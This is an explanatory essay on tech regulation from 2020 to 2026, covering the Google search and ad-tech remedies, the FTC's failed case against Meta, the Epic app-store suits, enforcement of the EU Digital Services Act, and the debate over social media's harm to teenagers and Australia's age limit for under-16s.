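Google's partners may now offer rival search engines alongside Google's, and Google can't make its payments depend on a placement that lasts more than a year. It must give "qualified competitors" a one-time copy of part of its search index, the database of web pages it draws results from, and regular data on how users respond to those results. Rivals can also buy Google's search results and advertisements while they develop their own. The order lasts six years, and a technical committee helps enforce it.

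The decision to allow payments may matter more than the decision on Chrome. Suppose Safari users' searches earn Google $100. A witness revealed at trial that Apple's share of such revenue is 36%, so Apple would get $36. Suppose Bing would earn only $30 from the same users, because its ads bring in less and some people would go back to Google. Microsoft could then give Apple all $30 and still lose the contract. Microsoft did offer Apple all of its search revenue, and Apple expected to earn less from that than from Google.

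Google argues that this proves it won on quality. The government answers that Bing is weaker partly because Google kept searches away from it for more than a decade. If the government is right, a ban on exclusive contracts changes little, because Google can still outbid rivals for the same defaults. Yet Mehta had good reason to hesitate over banning payments altogether. Mozilla depends on Google's money to develop Firefox, and if most iPhone users chose Google anyway, Google would keep those users without paying the $20 billion.

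Mehta wrote that predicting the future is "not exactly a judge's forte", and he was most uncertain about AI. Tens of millions of people were already asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and he thought this might do more for competition than a court could. He also wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance to chatbots. AI companies are among those interested in Google's data.

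Google appealed on January 16, 2026. Lee-Anne Mulholland, writing for the company in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (2026), said that sharing data would risk Americans' privacy and discourage competitors from building their own products. Most of the order took effect on February 3, the same day the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

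Google's main legal argument is that Mehta misapplied a test from the Microsoft case. In 2001 an appeals court asked whether Microsoft's conduct "reasonably appears capable" of helping to maintain its monopoly. Google says this test applies only after a court has found conduct unfair, to link that conduct to the monopoly, and that Mehta used it to decide whether the contracts were unfair. Google argues that this approach would condemn any large company for making an attractive offer, since attractive offers also help a company stay large.

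Google also objects that Mehta never measured how much of Google's position came from the contracts rather than from its better product, so he could not know whether the remedies were proportionate. No one can measure this precisely, because nobody has seen the search market develop without the contracts. The judges in the Microsoft case accepted this limit when they ruled on liability, reasoning that a company should bear the uncertainty its own conduct creates. But they wanted clearer evidence of causation before breaking up a company, and they threw out an order to split Microsoft in two.

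MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the government had asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision on payments. The states argued that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

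Putting the data sharing into practice has been slow. Mehta declined to pause it during the appeal, but only because a pause would have been premature when the license terms, the privacy safeguards and the list of qualified competitors were still far from settled. In October 2026 Google was still complaining that the government wanted measures beyond what Mehta had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

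### Google's advertising technology

The second Google case concerned the technology used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. The Justice Department and several states sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in Virginia that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for the software publishers use to manage their ad space and for the exchanges that auction it. She also found that Google had illegally tied its products in those two markets together. The European Commission also fined Google over its advertising technology in 2025.

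The tie worked through Google's advertisers. Millions of small businesses buy ads with a Google tool long known as AdWords, and for years their bids for ad space on non-Google websites went mainly through Google's exchange, AdX. Publishers needed those buyers, but AdX gave real-time bids only to publishers that also used Google's own publisher software, DFP, so publishers used DFP even if they preferred a rival product. AdX could then keep about 20% of each sale for many years without losing its customers.

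The Department of Justice asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code that runs DFP's auctions. It argued that the Supreme Court had routinely approved breakups in the years when it regularly heard cases on illegal monopolies, and that only a structural change would end Google's. Brinkema rejected both proposals on September 2, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*) and published her full reasons two weeks later.

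Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, gives a critical account of those reasons. Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex, and that rules on sharing data and working with competitors' products could do the same job. She accepted Google's argument that courts do not normally order a sale to remedy illegal tying. No buyer had committed to buying AdX, and AI might soon disrupt the market for ads on websites. According to the trade publication AdExchanger, she also thought conduct rules would help sooner than a breakup, which Google would fight for years on appeal.

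Brinkema did order Google to open its system. AdX must now send real-time bids to publishers that use other companies' software. AdX and DFP must both work with Prebid, a free auction system that many publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdWords may not favor Google's exchange when placing bids. These rules will last six years, though the government had wanted 15, and a court-appointed monitor will oversee them.

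According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google's executives kept offering new concessions while testifying, and the company added more after the trial. The promise about AdWords was one of these concessions. The request for a breakup therefore seems to have had some effect even though it failed, because it gave Google a reason to offer enough to make a sale look unnecessary.

Critics doubt that Google will follow the spirit of the rules. Montoya notes that whenever customers objected to a policy, Google dropped it and found another way to favor itself, and that the government presented evidence that Google had broken similar orders abroad. Government lawyers had warned that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Brinkema answered that courts do not break up companies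 to be certain that they will never offend again. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Macpherson (2026), policy director of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, expects Google to keep control of the market.

The critics have a good point about buyers. Several companies said they were interested in AdX but could not commit before examining its accounts, which is normal for a large purchase. If a court will not order a sale until a buyer has committed, and no buyer will commit before the order, the government can hardly ever obtain a forced sale.

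Brinkema's point about speed is stronger. Digiday, another trade publication, explained that a judge would almost certainly have suspended a forced sale during the appeals. Conduct rules can often start at once. PubMatic, which runs a rival exchange and would have gained from a weaker AdX, said it expected the remedies to create "a level playing field". But the search case shows that conduct rules can also take a long time to set up. Google can appeal them too, and each new dispute about their meaning uses up part of the six years.

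The Justice Department has not ruled out appealing the refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Publishers are also suing Google for money. In October 2026, Gannett, the Daily Mail and a large group of websites asked a New York judge not to postpone their trial while Google appeals the government's victory (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*).

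Courts are most willing to order a sale when a company built its monopoly through illegal purchases, because a sale then undoes the offense. Google developed Chrome itself. It got much of its advertising technology by buying DoubleClick in 2008, but Brinkema found in 2025 that the government had not proved that the purchase was anticompetitive. Purchases were the main issue in the case against Facebook.

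### Why the FTC lost against Meta

The FTC reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and let both go ahead. In December 2020 it sued to undo them. It argued that Facebook had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for sharing with friends and family, and had kept it by buying the companies most likely to challenge it. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the complaint in 2021 because it lacked evidence of a monopoly, but allowed a more detailed version to proceed in 2022. On November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial, he ruled for Meta.

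The result depended on which year the court used to assess competition. At the time of the purchases, Instagram was a small photo-sharing app and TikTok did not exist. When the FTC sued, TikTok had been in the United States for two years, yet Boasberg did not mention it in his opinions of 2021 and 2022. By the trial, more than 170 million Americans used it every month.

Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly in 2025, at the time of the trial, whether or not it had one in earlier years. He based this on the present tense in Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, under which the agency had sued. That section allows it to go to court when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law.

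Boasberg then asked who Meta's competitors were. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Meta case reports that its apps had changed so much that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at friends' posts. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers, much like those on TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg also considered what people did when an app became unavailable, as TikTok did in India after a 2020 ban and Facebook did during a 2021 outage. Users switched between these apps enough to convince him that they all belonged in one market.

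Meta accounted for about 30% of the time users spent in that market. Excluding YouTube, its share was 54% and falling. Boasberg noted that the Supreme Court had never found monopoly power in a company with a share below 75%, so Meta would have won whether or not YouTube was counted.

The trial also tested how well the consumer welfare standard suits free services. Since the apps were free, the FTC argued that Meta had in effect raised their price by making them worse, mainly by showing more ads. Boasberg answered that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had gained features. He concluded that ads did not bother users much, because people who saw none in one experiment spent only 7% more time on Facebook.

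The FTC also cited Meta surveys showing that users' opinions of the company had fallen for years. A Meta executive testified that the surveys measured the company's reputation rather than the quality of its apps, and that its reputation mostly followed news coverage. Boasberg agreed, so the public anger at Facebook that had helped make the lawsuit politically possible had almost no value as evidence.

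Boasberg's use of time as a measure is open to question. The students who would have paid to have TikTok shut down for everyone show that people don't necessarily prefer the apps they spend more time on. The American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong enforcement, argues that he relied too heavily on Meta's experiments about where users' time went. A person who scrolls through TikTok when Instagram is down may still have nowhere else to see a cousin's baby pictures. It is also well known that such evidence can mislead, because a monopolist usually raises its price until some customers start to leave for poor substitutes, which then look like competitors. But this problem arises only if Meta had already made its apps worse than competition would have allowed, and Boasberg found no proof that it had.

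The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. In its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), it said that no other court had required it to prove that a violation existed at the time of the decision. It wants the appeals court to consider whether Meta had a monopoly in 2020, when the FTC sued.

Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the agency in the Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado, the District of Columbia, Delaware, Florida* (2026). They want courts to decide first whether the company was breaking the law when the suit began, and only then what remedy makes sense today. They cite several appeals courts that judged market power based on the years before the complaint. They also warn that Boasberg's rule rewards delay, because a company that draws out a case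 for five years may escape liability if a new rival emerges in the meantime.

Meta can reply that a court should not break up a company that no longer has a monopoly. Under the states' method, a judge could find that Meta broke the law and still leave the company intact. The states think such a ruling would be worthwhile because it would warn other companies against buying their rivals. By contrast, the Washington Legal Foundation, which generally opposes business regulation, says in *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026) that needless lawsuits discourage innovation, and it accuses the FTC of "regulator's remorse."

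The states' reading seems fairer to a plaintiff that can't control how long a case takes, though the statute's wording gives Boasberg real support. Even if the FTC wins this point, to win the case it would still have to show that Facebook and TikTok were in separate markets in 2020. Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC Must 'Scale A Slick Wall' To Revive Meta Suit* that observers expect a hard appeal. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. The two sides were still exchanging briefs in the autumn of 2026.

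Whatever the appeals court decides, TikTok reduced Meta's share more than any American antitrust action had. Its new kind of product showed people videos chosen by an algorithm and worked without their friends joining first, so Meta's network of friends was little protection. Meta kept its position by copying the format, and its advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024.

### Amazon, Apple and the app stores

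Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported in September 2026 that the agencies had failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, and that their cases against Amazon and Apple had yet to reach trial. The FTC's main case against Amazon is currently scheduled for trial in early 2027. The Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple in March 2024, alleging that it made it harder to leave the iPhone by limiting rival smartwatches, digital wallets and messaging apps. Apple says the suit threatens the features that set its phones apart. A judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the case in June 2025.

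Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, has done more to change app fees than either federal antitrust agency. In August 2020 it added its own payment system to the game to avoid the 30% commission that Apple and Google charged. Both removed Fortnite from their stores, and Epic sued them the same day.

Epic lost most of its case against Apple. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had about 55% of the market for mobile game transactions, which was not enough to prove a monopoly. But she ruled that Apple had broken California's unfair competition law by forbidding developers to tell customers about cheaper ways to pay, and ordered it to stop.

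When the order took effect in January 2024, Apple allowed links to outside websites but charged a 27% commission on purchases made through them. On a $10 purchase, a developer would pay Apple $2.70 and a card company perhaps 30 cents, for a total of $3, the same as inside the app. Hardly any developers used the links. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in contempt of court and barred it from charging any commission on such purchases. In December 2025 an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said that Apple could charge something, and left the lower court to determine the amount.

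Epic did better against Google, although Android had always allowed other app stores. In December 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android apps. The jury had heard that Google paid phone makers and large game developers in ways that discouraged rival stores. Apple had needed no such deals because its system had been closed from the start. The judge ordered Google to open its Play store to rival stores, and Google lost its appeal in July 2025.

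Epic and Google then settled. In March 2026 Google announced that its standard commission would fall from 30% to 20% on purchases in apps and to 10% on subscriptions, with a further 5% in some countries for developers that use its payment system. A developer that pays 5% or less for payment processing keeps up to a dollar more than before on a $10 in-game purchase. Epic had asked for no damages and spent more than five years and a great deal of money to reach this result. Few developers could have done the same.

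## 2020 to 2026: the Digital Services Act

The DMA mainly protects businesses that depend on a gatekeeper. On the day it proposed the DMA in December 2020, the European Commission also proposed a companion law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), to protect people who use online services from illegal posts, dangerous goods and the design of the services themselves. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022. It began to apply to the first group of large platforms in August 2023 and to most other online services in February 2024.

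### What the Act kept and what it added

The DSA kept the E-Commerce Directive's protection from liability for users' posts and its ban on making services monitor everything. It leaves the definition of illegal content to other EU and national laws, so a post can be illegal in Germany and legal in Denmark.

The new duties concern how companies run their services. All but the smallest platforms must tell users why they removed or demoted a post, and must consider complaints about such decisions. The strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the same number as in the DMA. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists these duties, of which the main ones are:

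- They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.
- They must undergo independent audits.
- They must give researchers access to data.
- They must publish an archive of the advertisements they show.
- They must offer a version of their feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning on data about the user's interests and behavior.

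Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's well-being. A company must look for these risks in its own design and algorithms as well as in users' behaviour. According to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), on which national regulators sit, the company must also assess the risks again before launching a feature likely to affect them.

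The DMA lists forbidden practices, whereas much of the DSA requires each company to find its own problems and choose its own remedies. The DSA can therefore cover features that nobody had thought of in 2020. But the company knows far more about its service than the regulator does, and it can easily meet a broad duty to assess risks without examining them seriously.

### Which services it covers

The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. By August 2026 there were 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Peers notes that nearly half of the companies behind them are not American. The non-American services include the Chinese marketplaces AliExpress and Temu and the German fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando and Amazon both challenged their designations, lost in the EU's General Court and appealed.

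ChatGPT joined the list on August 31, 2026, together with Reddit and the games platform Roblox. It had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026), so it was clearly large enough, but its category was less obvious. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission treats it as a search engine, partly because it can answer questions. A search engine mostly points to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes its own text. The Act protects services from liability for material that others supply, and it remains unclear how far that protection extends to a chatbot's answers. By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with the duties for the largest services, which include assessing risks to minors, elections and users' well-being.

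### From the first questions to a fine

The Commission enforces the strictest duties itself. It usually starts by sending the company formal questions, and if it suspects a breach, it opens proceedings. It may then issue a preliminary finding, and the company can inspect the evidence and reply. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding in place of a fine. Otherwise the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would have been nearly $10 billion based on its 2024 revenue. The Commission can also impose further penalties for each day of delay. A ban is unlikely, since it would essentially require a platform to refuse to remove illegal content, and a court would have to be involved.

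The quickest case concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. It rewarded people for watching videos and inviting friends. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok paused them within days, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

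The European Commission sent Temu questions in June and October 2024 and opened proceedings at the end of October. It issued its preliminary finding in July 2025 and fined Temu €200 million on May 28, 2026 (*Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Temu was fined for a poor risk assessment, which relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had independent testers buy goods there, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Temu also failed to properly examine how its recommendations and its deals with influencers might spread illegal products. After the fine, it had three months to submit a plan for fixing the assessment, and the Board and the Commission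 then had a month each to respond.

### The fines on X and AliExpress

| Company | Proceedings opened | Preliminary finding | Fine | Main failings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading checkmark, poor advertising archive, obstacles for researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
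| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate measures against illegal and counterfeit products |

The first fine under the Act was imposed on X, formerly Twitter, for three breaches. The first breach concerned the blue checkmark beside an account's name. On Twitter it had meant that the company had checked who was behind a prominent account. X sold it to subscribers without meaningfully verifying their identity (The Paypers, *European Commission fines X EUR 120 million under Digital Services Act*), so other users could easily mistake an impostor for the real person. The second was an advertising archive that was slow and left out important information, such as who had paid for an advertisement. The third was that X did not let researchers collect public data independently, and its own procedure for giving them data was full of obstacles, according to the European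 Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the second and third breaches. X promised a faster archive with better search and more information about each advertisement. It also promised eligible researchers free data, quicker decisions on their applications, and terms that no longer forbid them to gather public data with software. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) acknowledges that the Board had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. In response, the Commission clarified several points that X must consider. X has six months to make the changes and must then have an outside auditor examine them, so nobody can yet tell whether researchers will get what they need.

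AliExpress received the largest fine. datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10* quotes the Commission's finding that AliExpress's system for detecting illegal products did not work properly. Sellers could also avoid checks by listing a product in the wrong category, and AliExpress did not properly apply its own penalties to sellers who broke the rules.

### The findings on addictive feeds

In 2026 the Commission took up the design of social media feeds, whose dangers are harder to establish than those of an unsafe toy. In July it issued a preliminary finding against Meta over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had not adequately assessed how these features affect users' physical and mental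 well-being. A month later Meta agreed to limit teenagers' use of its apps in some American states, and the Commission made clear that it expected an offer for Europe too, according to The Local's *EU demands Meta to protect our kids after US settlement* (2026).

TikTok had faced a similar finding in February, and another in July on the protection of minors. On November 6 the Commission issued a third, over the "For You" feed, which shows people more of what they watch. The Commission thinks this can trap vulnerable users in "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or weight loss. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users say they want.

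If a teenager watches 20 dieting videos to the end and then taps "not interested" on the next one, a feed that relies on viewing time has 20 signals in favor of such videos and one against. If the feed gave explicit choices more weight than viewing time, that one tap could outweigh the 20 views. TikTok already has such a button, but the Commission considers it ineffective. The company calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says users have direct control over what they see.

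*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) quotes a Commission official who describes the case as "addressing a business model". That description is fair, because the longer users watch, the more advertisements they see. If the Commission confirms the finding and TikTok has to change how it ranks videos, the DSA will have reduced the company's power to set its own terms. By early December 2026, however, the findings on feeds had not led to any fines.

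### Changed designs or more paperwork

The Commission's intervention over TikTok's advertisement archive is an example of a successful one. In May 2025 the Commission provisionally found that the archive did not properly show what advertisements contained, whom they targeted or who had paid for them. In December 2025, on the day it fined X, it accepted binding commitments from TikTok instead of imposing a fine. TikTok agreed to show each advertisement in full, as users see it, including the web address it links to, and to update the archive faster, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. A journalist investigating a fake investment scheme could then follow the link to the page where victims entered their details. The commitments make advertising more transparent but do not change what appears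 in users' feeds.

The Act entitles users of Facebook and Instagram to a feed without profiling. Meta offered one, but made it hard to find and returned people to the personalized feed when they reopened the app. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to respect the user's choice. The case came from Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, not from a regulator.

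On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made another set of Meta's promises binding. The company has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge its decisions on their posts, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

The annual risk reports are less encouraging. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) caution that the reports do not show whether companies are keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, without making clear what share of all such videos this was. Scott and Jahangir also found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime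 to its list of risks.

X's report shows how a company can describe a risk without addressing its own part in it. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but wrote mostly about images made elsewhere. The Commission had been investigating X since January 2026 over sexually explicit images made with X's own AI tool, Grok. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that one question in the case is whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

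The audits have been stricter than one might expect, given that companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2024, the first year, all but one of the 19 services audited received some negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). But a bad audit does not by itself make a company change. Pornhub's auditor has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row because it refuses to verify ages across its site. Pornhub argues that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

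The Board must identify the best ways to reduce risks, but in its second annual report, as in its first, it declined to call any measure "best" or even "good". The report does list design changes, such as switching off autoplay and infinite scroll for minors by default. Companies have changed some features, but regulators have not yet established which changes work.

The annual risk assessments still have some use. On December 3, 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam advertisements, many of which use fake videos of public figures to promote investments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta's first four annual assessments had all identified this risk, and that it had remained largely unchanged. After recording the problem for four years, Meta can hardly claim that it did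 not know. The Commission also used TikTok's assessments in this way. *Making sense of the Digital Services Act*, from the Berlin internet institute HIIG, argues that insight into what platforms do is the most pressing thing the Act can achieve, and that others can build on it. By that modest standard the assessments have begun to work, but only where a regulator reads them and acts.

### The free-speech objection

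Critics of the Act, many of them American, call it a censorship law. They accept that it does not order companies to remove lawful posts but expect its incentives to lead companies to do so. Terms such as "negative effects on civic discourse" are vague, and a company that leaves up a lawful but inflammatory post may worry about a fine of 6% of its turnover, while removing the post costs it almost nothing. Because platforms often apply one set of rules worldwide, Americans could lose posts as well. Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued in July 2025 that this was already happening. They described a Commission workshop exercise that treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

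The critics' best evidence is a public letter from Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for the Act, to X's owner, Elon Musk. Breton sent it in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on the platform. He warned Musk about amplifying harmful content and reminded him of X's duties under the Act. The Commission said it had not agreed to the letter's timing or wording, and Breton left the following month. Still, he had shown how an official could use a broad duty to put pressure on political speech.

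Defenders reply that the Act regulates procedures and illegal content, not opinions. Companies must consider freedom of expression when they choose measures against a risk. The Act also protects speakers from the platforms, which usually remove posts under their own rules rather than because a law requires it. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. People with strong cases are probably more likely to complain, so the error rate among all decisions may be much lower. The figure also doesn't show whether the Act led companies to remove more posts. But many users got back posts or accounts they might otherwise have lost.

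The decision against X supports the Act's defenders. None of the three breaches concerned an opinion, and X could comply without deleting any posts. The rules on the advertising archive and researchers' access give the public more information. The checkmark breach comes closest to speech, since the Commission objected to what X's badge implied about an account. But X may still sell a badge if it does not mislead people into thinking it has verified the account holder's identity. X has challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, with support from the US government.

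The defenders' reply fits the cases about feeds less well. Videos about sadness or dieting are mostly legal, and the Commission wants TikTok to recommend them less often to people they may harm. TikTok could do this without removing any video, and users would gain more say over their feeds. But a regulator would still influence how many people see lawful speech, which goes beyond procedure. The danger to free speech is small if the remedy gives more weight to users' choices, but much greater if officials decide which subjects a feed should show less. The Commission has yet to decide the rest of its case against X, which covers illegal content and the platform's recommendation system. That part of the case will test the objection more severely than the checkmark did.

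## 2021 to 2026: children's safety, age limits and jury verdicts

Early complaints in the techlash concerned data, elections and monopoly, until a leak from Facebook began to shift attention to children. Children had been at the center of the techlash for several years when the European Commission issued its provisional findings on addictive feeds.

### How the cause moved to children

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories about them that September, and Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee in October. The documents on teenage girls drew the most attention. One slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

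That figure was weaker than it sounded. It came from teenagers' own judgments of how Instagram had affected them, and it referred to girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook pointed out that for 11 of 12 problems in one survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Still, the company had studied the risk and told the public little about it, which exposed it to a charge of deception under existing state consumer law. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) recounts that attorneys general from eight states, including California, Florida, Tennessee and Vermont, led an investigation after the newspaper reports.

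The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt gave the movement a program in *The Anxious Generation*, published in March 2024. He argued that smartphones replaced free play in childhood between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. In an annual US government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. Haidt recommended no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play. After his wife read the book and told him to act, South Australia's premier proposed an age limit for social media in his state, and the federal government soon promised a national one.

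Privacy and antitrust bills had failed in Congress partly because the parties wanted different things from them. Both parties could support the same children's safety law, because conservatives saw it as a defense of parents' authority and progressives saw it as a restraint on corporations. People also accept limits for minors, as with alcohol, that they would reject for adults. The industry's usual defense, that people use its products by choice, is much less persuasive when the users are children.

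### The disputed science

Haidt's critics mostly accept that American teenagers' mental health got worse, but doubt that social media was the main cause. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of about 355,000 British and American adolescents. They found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined social media with television, and girls with boys. They put the correlation at up to about 0.2 for girls and social media alone.

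If girls are split evenly into heavier and lighter users of social media, a correlation of 0.2 would put about 56% of the heavier users in the more depressed half of all girls, compared with 44% of the lighter users. With a correlation of 0.06, the shares would be about 52% and 48%. The differences are larger at the extremes. Yvonne Kelly and colleagues found in 2018 that British 14-year-old girls who spent five or more hours a day on social media scored 50% higher on a scale of depressive symptoms than girls who spent one to three hours. For boys the difference was 35%.

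Correlations do not show whether social media use or distress came first. The psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed Haidt's book for the journal Nature, argued that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more. Studies that follow the same children over time disagree. Taylor Heffer and colleagues followed about 600 Canadian adolescents for two years and reported in 2019 that social media use did not predict later depressive symptoms, but that symptoms predicted later use among girls. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported that use predicted later symptoms, but symptoms did not predict later use, among nearly 12,000 American children followed from the age of nine or ten.

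Experiments can separate cause from effect. In the largest ones, economists paid people to deactivate their accounts and compared their mood with that of people who kept theirs. Another study compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times.

| Study | Participants | Estimated effect on mental health or well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2020 | About 1,700 American Facebook users, four weeks | Leaving improved it by 0.09 standard deviations |
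| Hunt Allcott and colleagues, 2025 | About 35,000 American users, six weeks before the 2020 election | Leaving improved it by 0.06 for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram |
| Luca Braghieri and colleagues, 2022 | Students at colleges that Facebook reached between 2004 and 2006 | Facebook's arrival worsened it by 0.085 |
| Christopher Ferguson, 2024 | 27 pooled experiments | Using less improved it by 0.09, which could be chance |

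An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of a line of 100 people, ordered from lowest to highest well-being, to about 54th place. An effect this small can still matter across a population. If 10% of a million teenagers are depressed and everyone's mental health worsens by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6%, which means 16,000 more depressed teenagers. But these effects are far too small to explain the whole trend. For depression among girls to rise from 12% to 29%, average mental health would have to worsen by about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly seven times as much.

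Haidt's best reply is that a person who leaves alone also loses touch with friends, so these experiments understate the benefit of everyone leaving. The experiment with TikTok and Instagram users on American campuses supports him, because many students would have paid for everyone to leave together. The college study measured Facebook's effect on whole campuses and still found it small, but Facebook then had no short videos or "like" button. Also, nearly all participants in these studies were adults. In the 2025 study, the benefit of leaving Instagram seemed to go mainly to women under 25, which suggests that teenage girls might gain more than average.

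The evidence therefore supports a small average harm, probably larger for girls and for the heaviest users. It does not show that social media caused most of the rise in depression. In a 2023 review, a committee of the US National Academies found too little evidence to conclude that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

### Australia's minimum age

Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, and the law took effect on December 10, 2025. It applied at first to ten services, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. Companies must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts, but children and parents face no penalty. A company can estimate a user's age from a face scan or account activity, or ask for identity documents, but it must offer an alternative to government ID.

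Some supporters of the age limit had interests of their own. News Corp's Australian newspapers campaigned for the limit soon after Meta said it would stop paying them for news.

In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. In December 2026 Meta reported that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts from Facebook and Instagram during the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). These totals are a poor measure of how many children left, because a child can have accounts on both services and register again after losing them.

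Surveys by Australia's online safety regulator found that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell by about a fifth, from 52.4% in December 2025 to 42.1% in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The share who used social media at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because anyone can still watch YouTube without signing in. The falls in account ownership were statistically significant for YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026).

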